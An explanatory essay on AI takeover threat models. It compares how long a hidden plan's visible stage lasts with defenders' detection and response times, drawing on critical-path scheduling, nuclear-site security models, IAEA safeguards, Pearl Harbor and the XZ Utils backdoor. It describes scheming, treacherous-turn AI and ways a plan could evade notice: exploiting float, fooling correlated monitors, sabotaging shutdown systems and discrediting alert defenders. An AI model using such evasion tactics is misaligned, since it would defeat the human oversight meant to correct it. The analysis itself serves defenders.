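# Takeover plans and the time defenders have to notice and respond

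## Why the total length of a plan can mislead

A takeover plan is a set of linked steps by which an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or many copies of one, would gain power that humans could not take back. The AI in such a plan is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can be mild. For example, chatbots often give answers that reflect a user's stated preferences rather than the facts, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls sycophancy. The worry about takeover concerns systems that can also make long plans and understand their own position. In one threat model from the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), highly capable systems of this kind might seek power because it helps with almost any goal.

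Official documents more often use the broader term *loss of control*. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites two definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report defines it as systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Takeover is loss of control that the AI causes on purpose.

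Arguments about whether a takeover could succeed often depend on how long the whole plan would take. A plan that took only hours would give people no chance to stop it. But if an AI needed years to gather money, computing power and equipment, people would not necessarily have years to notice and stop it.

### The critical path

Total length is less simple than it looks, because some steps can run side by side. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, gave the classic treatment, which grew out of engineering work at the chemical company DuPont. They drew a project as a network of jobs. The points where jobs meet are events, moments at which some jobs are complete and others can begin. If $y_{ij}$ is the duration of the job that leads from event $i$ to event $j$, the earliest time of each event follows from the events before it:

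$$t_0 = 0, \qquad t_j = \max_i\,(t_i + y_{ij})$$

The formula takes a maximum because no job can start at an event until every job leading to it has finished. A job is *critical* if delaying it delays the whole project by a comparable amount. A critical path is an unbroken chain of critical jobs from start to finish. It is the longest chain in the network, so its length is the shortest time in which the project can finish.

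Take an invented plan of five steps.

| Step | Must wait for | Duration | Earliest start and finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise money | nothing | 30 days | day 0 to day 30 |
| 2. Rent computers under false names | step 1 | 20 days | day 30 to day 50 |
| 3. Have equipment built | step 1 | 50 days | day 30 to day 80 |
| 4. Connect computers and equipment | steps 2 and 3 | 10 days | day 80 to day 90 |
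| 5. Use them to seize control | step 4 | 2 days | day 90 to day 92 |

The durations add up to 112 days, but the plan takes 92 because the renting happens while the equipment is being built. The critical path runs through steps 1, 3, 4 and 5. Renting the computers in five days instead of 20 would not shorten the plan, but building the equipment in 40 days instead of 50 would save ten days. Building it in ten days would save only 30, because the renting would then take longer than the building. The renting has 30 days of *float*, meaning it can start as late as day 60 without delaying anything else.

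Real projects show the same gap between total work and elapsed time. The textbook chapter *Fundamental Scheduling Procedures* describes a construction job with nine activities whose durations add up to 56 units of time. The job takes only 30, the length of the longest chain of activities that must be done in order, which runs from site clearing through excavation and formwork to pouring concrete. The simplest form of this scheduling method assumes that durations are fixed and that there are always enough workers and machines. An AI that can run many copies of itself comes closer to having enough workers than a builder with one crane does to having enough machines, at least for steps that consist of thinking or computer work.

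However, planners can partly choose how long each step takes. Kelley and Walker gave each job a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a shorter "crash" duration, the fastest it can be done no matter how much is spent. A planner in no hurry can take the cheap, slow option at every step. An AI that nobody suspects may be in no hurry, so a plan can be long because it is well hidden.

### Covert preparation, overt implementation

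The best-known account of a takeover in stages is in *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). In the first of its four phases, the "pre-criticality phase", researchers build a *seed AI*, a system that can improve its own intelligence. In the second, the "recursive self-improvement phase", the system becomes better at designing AI than its programmers, and its abilities increase rapidly.

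The "covert preparation phase" comes next. Bostrom writes that the AI's plan might involve "a period of covert action during which the AI conceals its intellectual development". It might pretend to be "cooperative and docile". Meanwhile it could escape from an isolated computer, spread over the internet, earn money and recruit human helpers. The "overt implementation phase" begins once the AI has "gained sufficient strength to obviate the need for secrecy". It might open with a "strike" against humans and any machines that could oppose the AI. Nearly all the work precedes the strike. In Bostrom's example, the AI has already spread its weapons around the world in amounts too small to detect, and they go into action at a pre-set time.

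Bostrom doesn't say how long the covert phase lasts, and he calls the concrete details "unknowable and intended for illustration only". The important part of his account is the order of events. He calls the underlying strategy the *treacherous turn*. In the passage of the book that appears separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" once it is strong enough.

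One sentence in the book bears more directly on timing but is easy to misapply: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." Bostrom is describing a *fast takeoff*, in which a machine goes from roughly human intelligence to far beyond it in "minutes, hours, or days". The sentence is about how fast intelligence grows and gives no figure for the length of a takeover plan.

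Many people have doubted that intelligence would grow so fast. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, collects several objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could get far ahead of the world by improving one thing. The researcher Katja Grace found little evidence that more effort reliably speeds up a technology. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested that growing complexity might stall AI progress, though he has since warned of irreversible loss of control. Even if the doubters are right and AI improves over decades, a misaligned system could prepare quietly for years, at whatever level of ability it had, and then move in a weekend.

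Later writers describe the same pattern more simply, and now usually call it *scheming*. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines this as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while pretending to be aligned, possibly until the operators can no longer control the system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) names two conditions that would make a takeover hard to prevent: few detectable signs beforehand and a rapid gain in power once it starts. These conditions are separate, and a plan's total length doesn't show whether either holds. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), experts disagree on whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it was in charge.

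Bostrom's phases depend on what the AI is trying to conceal, and an AI can try to hide something and fail. Dividing a plan by what defenders could observe is more useful for questions of timing. The *hidden stage* is the part in which outsiders could not observe anything that marks the plan as hostile. The *visible stage* runs from the first step that outsiders could observe and recognise as hostile until the plan succeeds or somebody stops it. A clumsy break-in that outsiders could recognise as hostile would already belong to the visible stage, even if it happened during Bostrom's covert phase.

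The five-step plan can give defenders more or less time to respond without any change to its steps, their durations or its total length. Suppose the first step outsiders could recognise as hostile is renting computers under false names. On the schedule in the table, renting starts on day 30, 62 days before the plan finishes. Renting takes only 20 of those days, but the plan cannot succeed until the equipment is ready too, whether or not anyone can see the workshop. If the planner instead uses the float to start renting on day 60, the plan still finishes on day 92, but defenders have only 32 days. Defenders who need 40 days to notice and act could therefore stop the plan on the original schedule but not on the revised one.

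### Two plans against the same defenders

Whether defenders can act in time against a takeover plan depends on how long the plan still has to run once outsiders could see it, compared with how long defenders take to notice, understand and act. The plan's total length does not determine this.

Two more invented plans show the difference. In both, defenders need three weeks, say one to recognise that something hostile is happening and two to agree on a response and carry it out. Defenders have to deliberate before they can act. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to work out what the attack meant for national security and discuss courses of action before they could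 recommend anything.

In the five-year plan, copies of an AI do ordinary work in banks, power companies and ministries, and do it well. Meanwhile, they leave themselves hidden access to the systems they maintain, and nothing that outsiders could observe gives them away. After five years they use all of this access at once, and two days later they control enough that nobody can dislodge them.

In the four-month plan, an AI acts openly from the first day. It takes over a group of data centres, locks out the staff and starts building the machines it needs to defend itself. After four months, humans could no longer take the sites back.

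The five-year plan is fifteen times as long as the four-month plan, but only the five-year plan finishes before the defenders respond. It ends on the second day of its visible stage, while the defenders are still working out what is happening, and their response comes 19 days too late. The same defenders respond to the four-month plan on day 21, about 100 days before it would end.

The length of the hidden stage doesn't affect how late the response is. If that stage lasts fifty years instead of five, the response is still 19 days late. The same is true if it lasts one week and the whole plan takes only nine days. Defenders could respond in time only if they acted within two days or if something exposed the plan earlier.

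The total length of a plan limits how much warning defenders can get, because the visible stage cannot be longer than the whole plan. If a plan takes ten days and defenders need three weeks, they will be too late even if they can see everything from the start. A plan that takes hours therefore leaves defenders too little time if they need longer than that. But a plan that takes years does not guarantee enough warning, because perhaps only the last two days are visible.

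A long hidden stage can still help defenders indirectly. It leaves more time for a slip that exposes the plan and starts the visible stage earlier. It also gives people time to improve their general defences, even if they know nothing of the plan. Bostrom makes a similar point about slow takeoffs, which he thinks would give political processes excellent opportunities to adapt. In the example, five hidden years might be enough to cut the response time from three weeks to one, which would still be five days too slow.

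### Whether the plan or the response would work

The comparison assumes that the AI can carry out its plan. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cited the International AI Safety Report for the judgement that current capabilities were insufficient for loss of control. It added that evidence of the relevant abilities was growing, and that systems already used their limited abilities in certain scenarios. Such judgements go out of date quickly. This one also applies differently to the two invented plans, since one requires years of flawless concealment and the other requires holding buildings against an alerted state. Either plan could fail even if defenders did nothing. A plan with five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, would succeed about one time in three.

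A response that comes in time can still fail. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three last resorts against a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to hunt it down. Vermeer chose them partly because a single actor could, in principle, use them at short notice. According to Deep News' press summary, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none proved reliable, and the drawbacks include catastrophic collateral damage. Defenders who respond to the four-month plan on day 21 could still fail to stop it in the remaining 100 days.

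The hidden stage can also weaken the defenders' response. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that by the time anyone uncovers a scheming model, it could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. Defenders who discover a model after five years of hidden access might therefore fail to stop it even if they respond the same day.

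## The race between the plan and the response

A takeover plan outruns its defenders if

$$V < D + R$$

The *visible path*, $V$, is the critical path through all the work still unfinished when the visible stage begins. The *detection time*, $D$, runs from the first step that outsiders could observe and recognise as hostile until defenders recognise it. The *response time*, $R$, runs from then until defenders have stopped the plan. For both invented plans, $D + R$ was 7 + 14 = 21 days, while $V$ was 2 days for the five-year plan and about 120 days for the four-month plan.

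Unfinished work counts towards $V$ even if nobody can see it. In the five-step plan, the renting of computers on day 30 was the first step that outsiders could recognise as hostile. The renting and the two steps that follow it take 20 + 10 + 2 = 32 days, but a workshop out of sight still needs 50 days to finish the equipment. So

$$V = \max(20,\,50) + 10 + 2 = 62 \text{ days}$$

The hidden workshop gives the defenders 30 more days than the visible steps alone would suggest.

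The renting is off the critical path, but it is the most important job in the plan for the defenders because their time to respond starts with it. Delaying it by its full 30 days of float cuts $V$ to 32 days. Delaying it further doesn't shorten $V$, because the renting is then on the critical path and each extra day also delays the finish by a day. In general, $V$ cannot be shorter than the longest chain of work that begins with the first visible step. To shorten $V$ further, the planner has to hide that step, do without it, or speed up the chain.

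$V$ should use the shortest durations the attacker could achieve by rushing. An attacker who had been building slowly to avoid attention might speed up on learning that somebody had noticed. If the attacker could finish the equipment in 25 days instead of the planned 50, $V$ would be 37 days.

### Detection, delay and response

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have made this comparison since at least the 1970s. Much of their method comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that trains people to guard nuclear material. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of Sandia training slides, divides the work into three functions. Detection means sensing an intruder, passing on the alarm and judging whether it is real. Delay is the time that barriers and distances add to the intruder's task. Response means getting guards to the right place and stopping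 the attack.

Detection includes judging the alarm, because sensors also react to animals and weather. Sandia National Laboratories' *Critical Components of the Physical Protection System (PPS)* (2013) states, "An alarm without assessment is not detection." The chance of detection falls as the gap between alarm and assessment grows, since a guard who checks the camera five minutes late may see an empty fence. Similarly, $D$ ends only when defenders recognise a step as hostile, so an unread warning in a log does not end it.

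According to the US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a "time race" between the intruder and the guards begins when a sensor triggers. Delay before detection does not count, because an undetected intruder with enough time can get through any barrier. In an example from the US military's building criteria, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), an intruder climbs a fence in 8 to 10 seconds, crosses open ground, and spends one or two minutes breaking into the building. A hardened interior door takes another two to four minutes, and the work inside takes three. The nominal total is 8 minutes 39 seconds. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm, the guards have nearly all of that time to respond. If the first alarm comes from the motion sensor in the last room, they have only three minutes, and the hardened door has given them no extra time.

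The hidden stage of a takeover plan works like a very high fence with no sensor on it.

Sandia calls its version of the inequality the *principle of timely detection*. As Aragon states it, the protection system's response time must be less than the time the intruder still needs after first detection. The response time starts at the first alarm, so it includes the assessment as well as the guards' journey. It excludes any earlier time an intruder spent in view of a sensor that failed to go off. That time is part of $D$, and the Sandia method accounts for it by giving each sensor a probability of detection.

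The *critical detection point* is the last point on the intruder's path at which detection still leaves the guards enough time to respond. The guards can fail to respond in time because the first alarm comes too late, the barriers after it are too weak, or the guards themselves are too slow.

### A plan with three visible steps

Suppose a takeover plan has three visible steps. The plan has 30 days left to run when the AI takes the first step, 12 days at the second and 3 days at the third. Defenders have a 0.2 chance of recognising the first step as hostile. If they miss it, they have a 0.5 chance of recognising the second, and if they miss that too, a 0.9 chance of recognising the third. They recognise a step immediately or not at all, and their response takes 10 days from that point. $V$ is 30 days in every case, because the visible stage begins with the first step.

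| First step recognised | Chance | $D$ | $D + R$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0 days | 10 days | in time |
| Second | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 18 days | 28 days | in time |
| Third | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 27 days | 37 days | 7 days late |
| None | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04 | – | – | no response |

The critical detection point is the second step. Defenders respond in time unless they miss both of the first two steps, so the chance of interruption is

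$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

Defenders would notice this plan 96 per cent of the time and interrupt it 60 per cent of the time. The difference comes entirely from the excellent detector at the third step, which detects the plan too late for them to interrupt it. Making that detector perfect or switching it off would leave the chance of interruption at 60 per cent. Improving the poor detector at the first step from a 20 per cent chance of detection to 50 per cent would raise the chance of interruption to 75 per cent. The critical detection point also depends on the attacker's pace. If the attacker cut more than two days from the work after the second step, only detection at the first step would leave enough time to respond.

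### EASI and the chance of interruption

With fixed times, detection is either early enough or useless. Real guards are sometimes quick and sometimes slow, and so are real intruders. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented a method that allows for this and was simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. The name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. The derivation appears in Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with $D$ and $R$, the formula is

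$$P(I) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, a_i \prod_{j=1}^{i-1} (1 - a_j)$$

$P(I)$ is the probability of interruption on a path with $n$ sensors, numbered in the order in which the intruder meets them.

- $a_i$ is the chance that sensor $i$ leads to an alarm that reaches the guards. It equals $p_i c$, where $p_i$ is the chance that the sensor detects the intruder and $c$ is the chance that the message gets through.
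- The product is the chance that every earlier sensor failed to produce an alarm. For the first sensor it equals 1.
- $r_i$ is the chance that the guards arrive in time if the first alarm comes from sensor $i$.

To find $r_i$, let $T_i$ be the time the intruder still needs after sensor $i$, and $G$ the time the guards need. The guards arrive in time if $T_i - G > 0$. EASI treats the two times as independent and normally distributed, so all that matters is the average margin compared with its spread:

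$$z_i = \frac{E(T_i) - E(G)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(T_i) + \mathrm{var}(G)}}, \qquad r_i \approx \frac{e^{1.7 z_i}}{1 + e^{1.7 z_i}}$$

If the guards and the intruder need the same time on average, $z_i$ is 0 and $r_i$ is one half. If the times never vary, $r_i$ jumps from 0 to 1 once the guards have any time to spare, and the formula reduces to the calculation for the three-step plan. Sandia National Laboratories has also taught this simpler version. Its *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) defines the probability of interruption as the cumulative probability of detection up to and including the critical detection point.

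Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, works through a sabotage attempt in which the intruder gets through a fence, crosses open ground, breaks through a locked outer door, walks down a hallway and breaks through an inner door. This takes 10.6 minutes on average. The guards need 4 minutes to respond, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and an alarm has a 0.9 chance of reaching them.

| Sensor | Chance of an alarm ($a_i$) | Time left | Chance guards are in time ($r_i$) | Contribution to $P(I)$ |
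|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera outside | 0.27 | 7.6 min | almost 1 | 0.27 |
| Outer door | 0.87 | 3.6 min | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Inner door | 0.87 | 0.1 min | almost 0 | 0.00 |

The total probability of interruption is 0.352. Both door sensors detect the intruder 97 per cent of the time, but most of the protection comes from a camera that detects only 30 per cent of intruders. Guards responding to an alarm from the outer door typically arrive 24 seconds too late. When Sasser cut their response time from 4 minutes to 3, the probability of interruption rose to about 0.88. Raising the camera's detection chance from 0.3 to 0.8, with the guards still taking 4 minutes, increased it to 0.751.

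The calculation does not include the 3 minutes before the intruder comes into the camera's view. Bennett and Sasser write that times before the first sensor "are not part of the solution", so the answer would still be 0.352 if the fence took an hour to cut through.

Sasser also considered a barrier that would close off the hallway when the outer door's alarm sounded. If it lengthened the walk from half a minute to between 2 and 2.5 minutes, the probability would approach 0.9. Similarly, defenders who cannot yet stop a plan may be able to slow down what remains of it, which lengthens $V$ after detection. Suspending an AI system's access to money and outside computers while people investigate would do this, if the plan still needed them.

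Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a later exercise, shows how the critical detection point can move. An intruder crosses a site and breaks into a reactor building to set explosives next to plutonium. The guards take 146 seconds on average to respond. The last useful chance to detect the intruder comes at the end of the run to the reactor building, with 164 seconds left in the attack, and the probability of interruption is 0.54. If the guards respond in 90 seconds, an alarm at the building's vehicle doors also comes early enough, and the probability rises to 0.88. Adding barriers around the plutonium that delay the intruder by another two minutes raises it to 0.99. Adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence as well leaves it at 0.99.

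The first of those figures also shows the effect of uncertain timing. A calculation with fixed times would have given about 0.78, the chance of an alarm by the critical detection point. EASI gives 0.54 because the guards have an average of only 18 seconds to spare and their response time has a standard deviation of 44 seconds, so they are often late even when the alarm comes by that point.

The defence against the three-step takeover plan has the same weakness. If the defenders recognise the second step, they have only two days to spare. Suppose their response still averages 10 days but has a standard deviation of 3 days, so it sometimes comes too late even though the average is fast enough. The chance of interruption then falls from 0.6 to about 0.51, and the third detector now contributes less than 0.01.

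Interrupting an attack is not the same as defeating it. For Sandia National Laboratories, interruption means that enough guards arrive to make the intruder break off and deal with them. *Neutralisation* means that the intruder then surrenders, flees or is captured or killed. The effectiveness of the system on a given path is the product of the two probabilities:

$$P_E = P_I \times P_N$$

If a timely response to the three-step plan worked only half the time, the defenders' chance would be 0.3 instead of 0.6. The probability of responding in time and the probability that the response works must describe the same attack, which is hard to ensure. Sandia's instructors called their classroom shortcut for combining them "now-discredited", and working analysts simulate whole attacks in detail instead. The inequality at the start of this section requires more than interruption, because $R$ ends only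 when the plan has stopped.

### Time-based security

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, brought the comparison to computers. A network is secure, as Schwartau put it in a later article, if

$$P > D + R$$

where $P$ is the time for which the protection holds out (not a probability), $D$ is the time needed to detect the attack and $R$ is the time needed to react. Put $V$ in place of $P$ and this is the condition for defenders to beat a takeover plan.

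Schwartau's first example is a jewellery shop. One blow of a hammer breaks the window, so $P$ is zero. The alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers assume they have two minutes before the police arrive. The shop's *exposure*, $E = D + R$, is 121 seconds, and its owners should ask how much a thief can carry off in that time. Schwartau recommends assuming that $P$ is zero for computer networks too. This is the safest assumption because nobody can measure how long a firewall will hold against an attack that nobody has seen yet. If it takes 10 seconds to detect an attack, 2 minutes to notify someone, 5 minutes for that person to reach a keyboard and 2 minutes to fix the problem, the exposure is 9 minutes 10 seconds. These times are optimistic, and Schwartau notes that notification alone takes as long as 64 hours in some cases.

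Nobody can say what $V$ would be for a future takeover plan, but defenders can still use the inequality by estimating their own $D + R$ from drills and past incidents. Any plan with a visible path shorter than $D + R$ would finish before they could stop it. For example, an organisation that needs three weeks to notice and act is vulnerable to any plan that can finish within three weeks of becoming visible.

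Any reduction in exposure helps against a theft, because if the police arrive in one minute instead of two, the thieves leave with perhaps half as much. A reduction helps against a takeover only if it lets defenders respond before the plan is complete. Cutting $D + R$ from three weeks to one would let them respond in time to a plan that needs ten days, but not to one that needs two.

Schwartau considered reaction the most critical part of the rule and the most neglected. Some companies almost came to a halt during attacks because they had no policy on how to respond. Schwartau proposed that management agree in advance on what an administrator could do on detecting a particular condition. The administrator could then act first and telephone the managers and lawyers afterwards, which shortens $R$ without new technology.

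### Nuclear safeguards

A takeover plan is more like a state secretly diverting nuclear material to build a bomb than like a burglary. The state can prepare out of sight for years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material to check for such diversion, and it schedules its inspections to catch a state before it can finish a bomb.

One side of the race is the *conversion time*, the time needed to turn a given material into the finished metal components of a nuclear weapon. The other is the *timeliness detection goal*, the target time for inspectors to detect a sudden diversion. The agency's 2001 safeguards glossary gives figures for both.

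| Diverted material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as unirradiated oxides, other compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

According to the glossary, detection time "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times". The goals for irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium fit this, since they equal the longest estimated conversion times. The goal for unirradiated material is longer than the conversion time, and for weapons-grade metal it is three to four times as long. If inspectors came once a month, a state could remove metal the day after a visit and finish making components about three weeks before the next one.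 The goals also cover only detection, so any government response to a violation takes further time.

The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the state has already built every facility it needs, tested its processes with substitute materials, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. They also leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the device. A real programme would probably need longer, so detection after the deadline in the table could still come before the state had a working bomb.

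The IAEA assumes that the hidden work is already complete when the visible stage begins, which makes $V$ in the inequality as short as it could be. People planning defences against an AI takeover could make the same assumption. They would then estimate how long the last detectable part of an unknown plan would take if everything else were ready, and would not need to estimate how far the plan had got.

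The inspection standard covers reliability as well as speed. The 2001 glossary sets the probability of detecting a diversion through material accounting at 90 per cent where the agency wants a high level of assurance and at 20 per cent where it accepts a low one. The agency usually keeps the probability of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less, because inspectors have to investigate every discrepancy. Defenders looking for the first signs of a takeover would face the same trade-off. A more sensitive detector finds a hostile step sooner but also produces more alarms to assess, and a backlog can lengthen $D$.

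The IAEA kept the same conversion times in its 2022 glossary but changed its definition of detection time. In 2001 the term meant the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, which is a limit on $D$. It now means an estimate of the time available to detect a step, for example from the diversion until the end of the path, which is close to $V$.

### Known paths and rehearsed guards

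The inequality applies to any plan that somebody could stop, but its terms are far easier to estimate for a guarded site, because the building is fixed and analysts can walk around it. *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* (Rodriguez, 2007) describes how analysts divide a site into areas, list every door, fence, wall and duct between them, and draw all the realistic routes to the target, usually hundreds. Software then ranks the routes, and analysts judge the site by the weakest one.

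Nobody can draw such a diagram for taking over a country. The 0.6 in the three-step example applies to one plan, and an AI that could choose among plans would look for one with a lower figure. So a calculation for one plan sets an upper limit on how safe the defenders are against a well-informed attacker. Sasser acknowledged that even for buildings, EASI evaluates a given sequence of actions but cannot show which sequences to evaluate.

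The tasks in a break-in also happen in sequence, because an intruder must reach the inner door before opening it. EASI can therefore add up the task times. But many copies of an AI could work on several branches of a plan at once. The time remaining would then be the duration of the longest chain of unfinished tasks, as in the renting example. Somebody who had discovered only one branch could not calculate that duration.

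A real site's other advantage is its guards, whose response can be planned and tested. Sandia's simplified version of EASI treats the response time as a reliable figure taken from response plans. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) recommends performance tests to check whether a system works as designed, and includes a sample plan for testing response time. It allows expert judgement where test data are missing. Estimates of the response time to a takeover have to rely mostly on such judgement. The spread around any assumed average for $R$ must be large when a committee like the one in RAND's exercise first has to work out what is happening, and EASI shows how much a large spread can reduce the chance of responding in time.

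EASI's independence assumptions are doubtful too. It multiplies together each sensor's chance of failing, which assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. An AI that had learned to deceive one monitoring system might well deceive others built in the same way. In the three-step plan, if defenders would miss the first step whenever they would miss the second, the chance of interruption falls from 0.6 to 0.5. EASI also assumes that the guards' speed doesn't depend on the intruder's progress, but a scheming AI might use its hidden stage to sabotage the systems meant to shut it down.

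An AI system already at work inside a company is more like an employee than an intruder climbing a fence, and employees have always been the harder problem for physical security. Sandia National Laboratories notes that insiders have some combination of knowledge, access and authority that typically lets them bypass part of the protection. Its analysts use separate worksheets, rather than the path software, to assess insiders acting alone. Schwartau left insiders out of the network example. An insider starts inside the outer fence and past most of the sensors, so the first step that reveals the plan may come very near the end of the plan.

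## What counts as visible, and how long a plan can stay hidden

When the AI in the five-step plan rents computers under a false name, the rental company has a record of the order. This makes the step *observable*, because evidence of it exists where outsiders could look. The step is *observed* when an employee reads the record, and *recognised as hostile* when an employee works out that the customer doesn't exist and that whoever placed the order means harm. It is *traced* when investigators establish which AI system placed the order.

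People say "detected" for any of these, but they affect the race differently. $V$ depends on what defenders could have recognised, whether or not anyone looked. $D$ continues if someone reads the record but doesn't recognise its significance. Tracing the plan to its source counts towards $R$ only if defenders need to know the source to stop the plan. Otherwise, they can trace it afterwards.

Which steps defenders could recognise depends partly on what they routinely check. Suppose the rental company never checks its customers' names, so it can't tell a false name from a real one. The first recognisable step might then be connecting the computers to the equipment on day 80, which makes $V$ 12 days. If the company starts checking names, the rental on day 30 becomes recognisable and $V$ rises to 62 days. Better monitoring can therefore lengthen $V$ as well as shorten $D$.

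Defenders can't recognise some steps in a takeover plan however closely they look, because honest people do the same things. Hiring staff, buying shares and fixing faults in other people's software are all observable but usually innocent. A gradual takeover made up entirely of such steps might never look hostile.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

At 7:02 on the morning of 7 December 1941, two US Army privates at a radar station in Hawaii picked up a formation of aircraft about 130 miles to the north. It was larger than anything they had ever seen, according to the National Park Service's *Remembering Pearl Harbor*. They reported it to Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a new and untrained officer at the temporary information centre. Tyler assumed the aircraft were twelve B-17 bombers due from the mainland that morning. In fact they were more than 180 Japanese aircraft, less than an hour from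 attacking.

Tyler told the radar crew not to worry. According to the National Park Service's *Opana Radar Site*, the privates kept plotting the aircraft until they lost contact at 7:40, then left for breakfast. The Army had observed the attack for 38 minutes without recognising it. Even if Tyler had recognised it at once, the defenders would have had less than an hour to respond.

The radar contact was only the last of many clues. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter separated *signals*, clues that pointed to the attack, from *noise*, irrelevant or misleading information. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes her conclusion that the United States missed the attack not for lack of relevant materials but because of "a plethora of irrelevant ones". In Washington, signals about Hawaii arrived among a vast number from Europe, and Japan ran an elaborate deception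 programme. The most valuable source was MAGIC, the decoded Japanese messages, which were so secret that only a few people saw them, and only briefly. Each assumed the others would read the messages the same way, and nobody ever had all the signals at one time.

Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, report that intelligence circles call this "the Roberta Wohlstetter Problem". They also quote a finding that signals now described as unmistakable warnings were ambiguous in December 1941, when there was also plenty of evidence for the wrong interpretations. After an attack, almost any early clue looks like something a competent person should have recognised. A historian estimating $V$ who starts the visible stage at the earliest such clue will make $V$ too long and overstate how much time the defenders had. It is fairer to ask whether someone with the information available that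 day could have told the step apart from innocent ones.

### Warnings that leaders dismiss

The political scientist Richard Betts put more of the blame on the people who receive warnings. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that major failures to anticipate attacks come mainly from leaders' psychology, since leaders often dismiss correct estimates. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) made the same case using the wars of the mid-twentieth century. Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941 but believed he could prevent it by taking no defensive measures that might provoke Germany.

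Dismissing a warning can be reasonable after a false alarm. The Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The chief of staff, David Elazar, was wrong in May. According to a personal communication that Betts cites, he then lost credibility in arguments with intelligence officers and could not persuade colleagues in October, when he was right.

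A correct warning can also discredit the people who give it. Betts's article cites Avi Shlaim, another scholar of the 1973 war, who argued that an attacker who has lost the advantage of surprise may call off the attack, which makes the people who predicted it look wrong. An AI could discredit the most alert defenders this way by pausing its plan whenever somebody grew suspicious, though this would delay the plan somewhat.

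Better organisation might help, but Betts doubted that it could prevent such failures. The CIA's reviewer, L. B. Kirkpatrick, believed that postwar reforms had substantially eliminated many of the weaknesses that Wohlstetter described. Betts replied to such arguments that the evidence is ambiguous whoever handles it, and that reforms decay. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, restates Betts's position as the paradox that accurate signals always exist before a significant failure, yet failures are inevitable. The claim that accurate signals always exist is easier to believe in hindsight, because anyone who searches the files after a disaster already knows what to look for.

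Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, distinguishes three ways a warning can fail: analysts may misjudge the threat, their warning may not reach the right people, or those people may not accept it. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the others. If an analyst recognises a hostile step on Monday and a minister accepts the warning on Friday, the four days can be counted in either $D$ or $R$. The sum $D + R$ is the same either way, so the choice doesn't change who wins.

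### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. In February 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan released a version containing a *backdoor*, hidden code that would let anyone with the right key run commands on other people's computers without logging in. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) gives the dates.

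| Date | Event | Days since first patch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch | 0 |
| 22 April to 22 June 2022 | Strangers press the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to accept patches faster and share control | 175–236 |
| 30 December 2022 | Jia Tan can now change the code directly | 427 |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan publishes the first release with the backdoor | 848 |
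| 4 March 2024 | Testing tools start reporting errors at the backdoor's entry point | 857 |
| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan publishes a second release that removes the errors and keeps the backdoor | 862 |
| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, finds the backdoor and privately warns Linux developers | 881 |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund warns the public | 882 |

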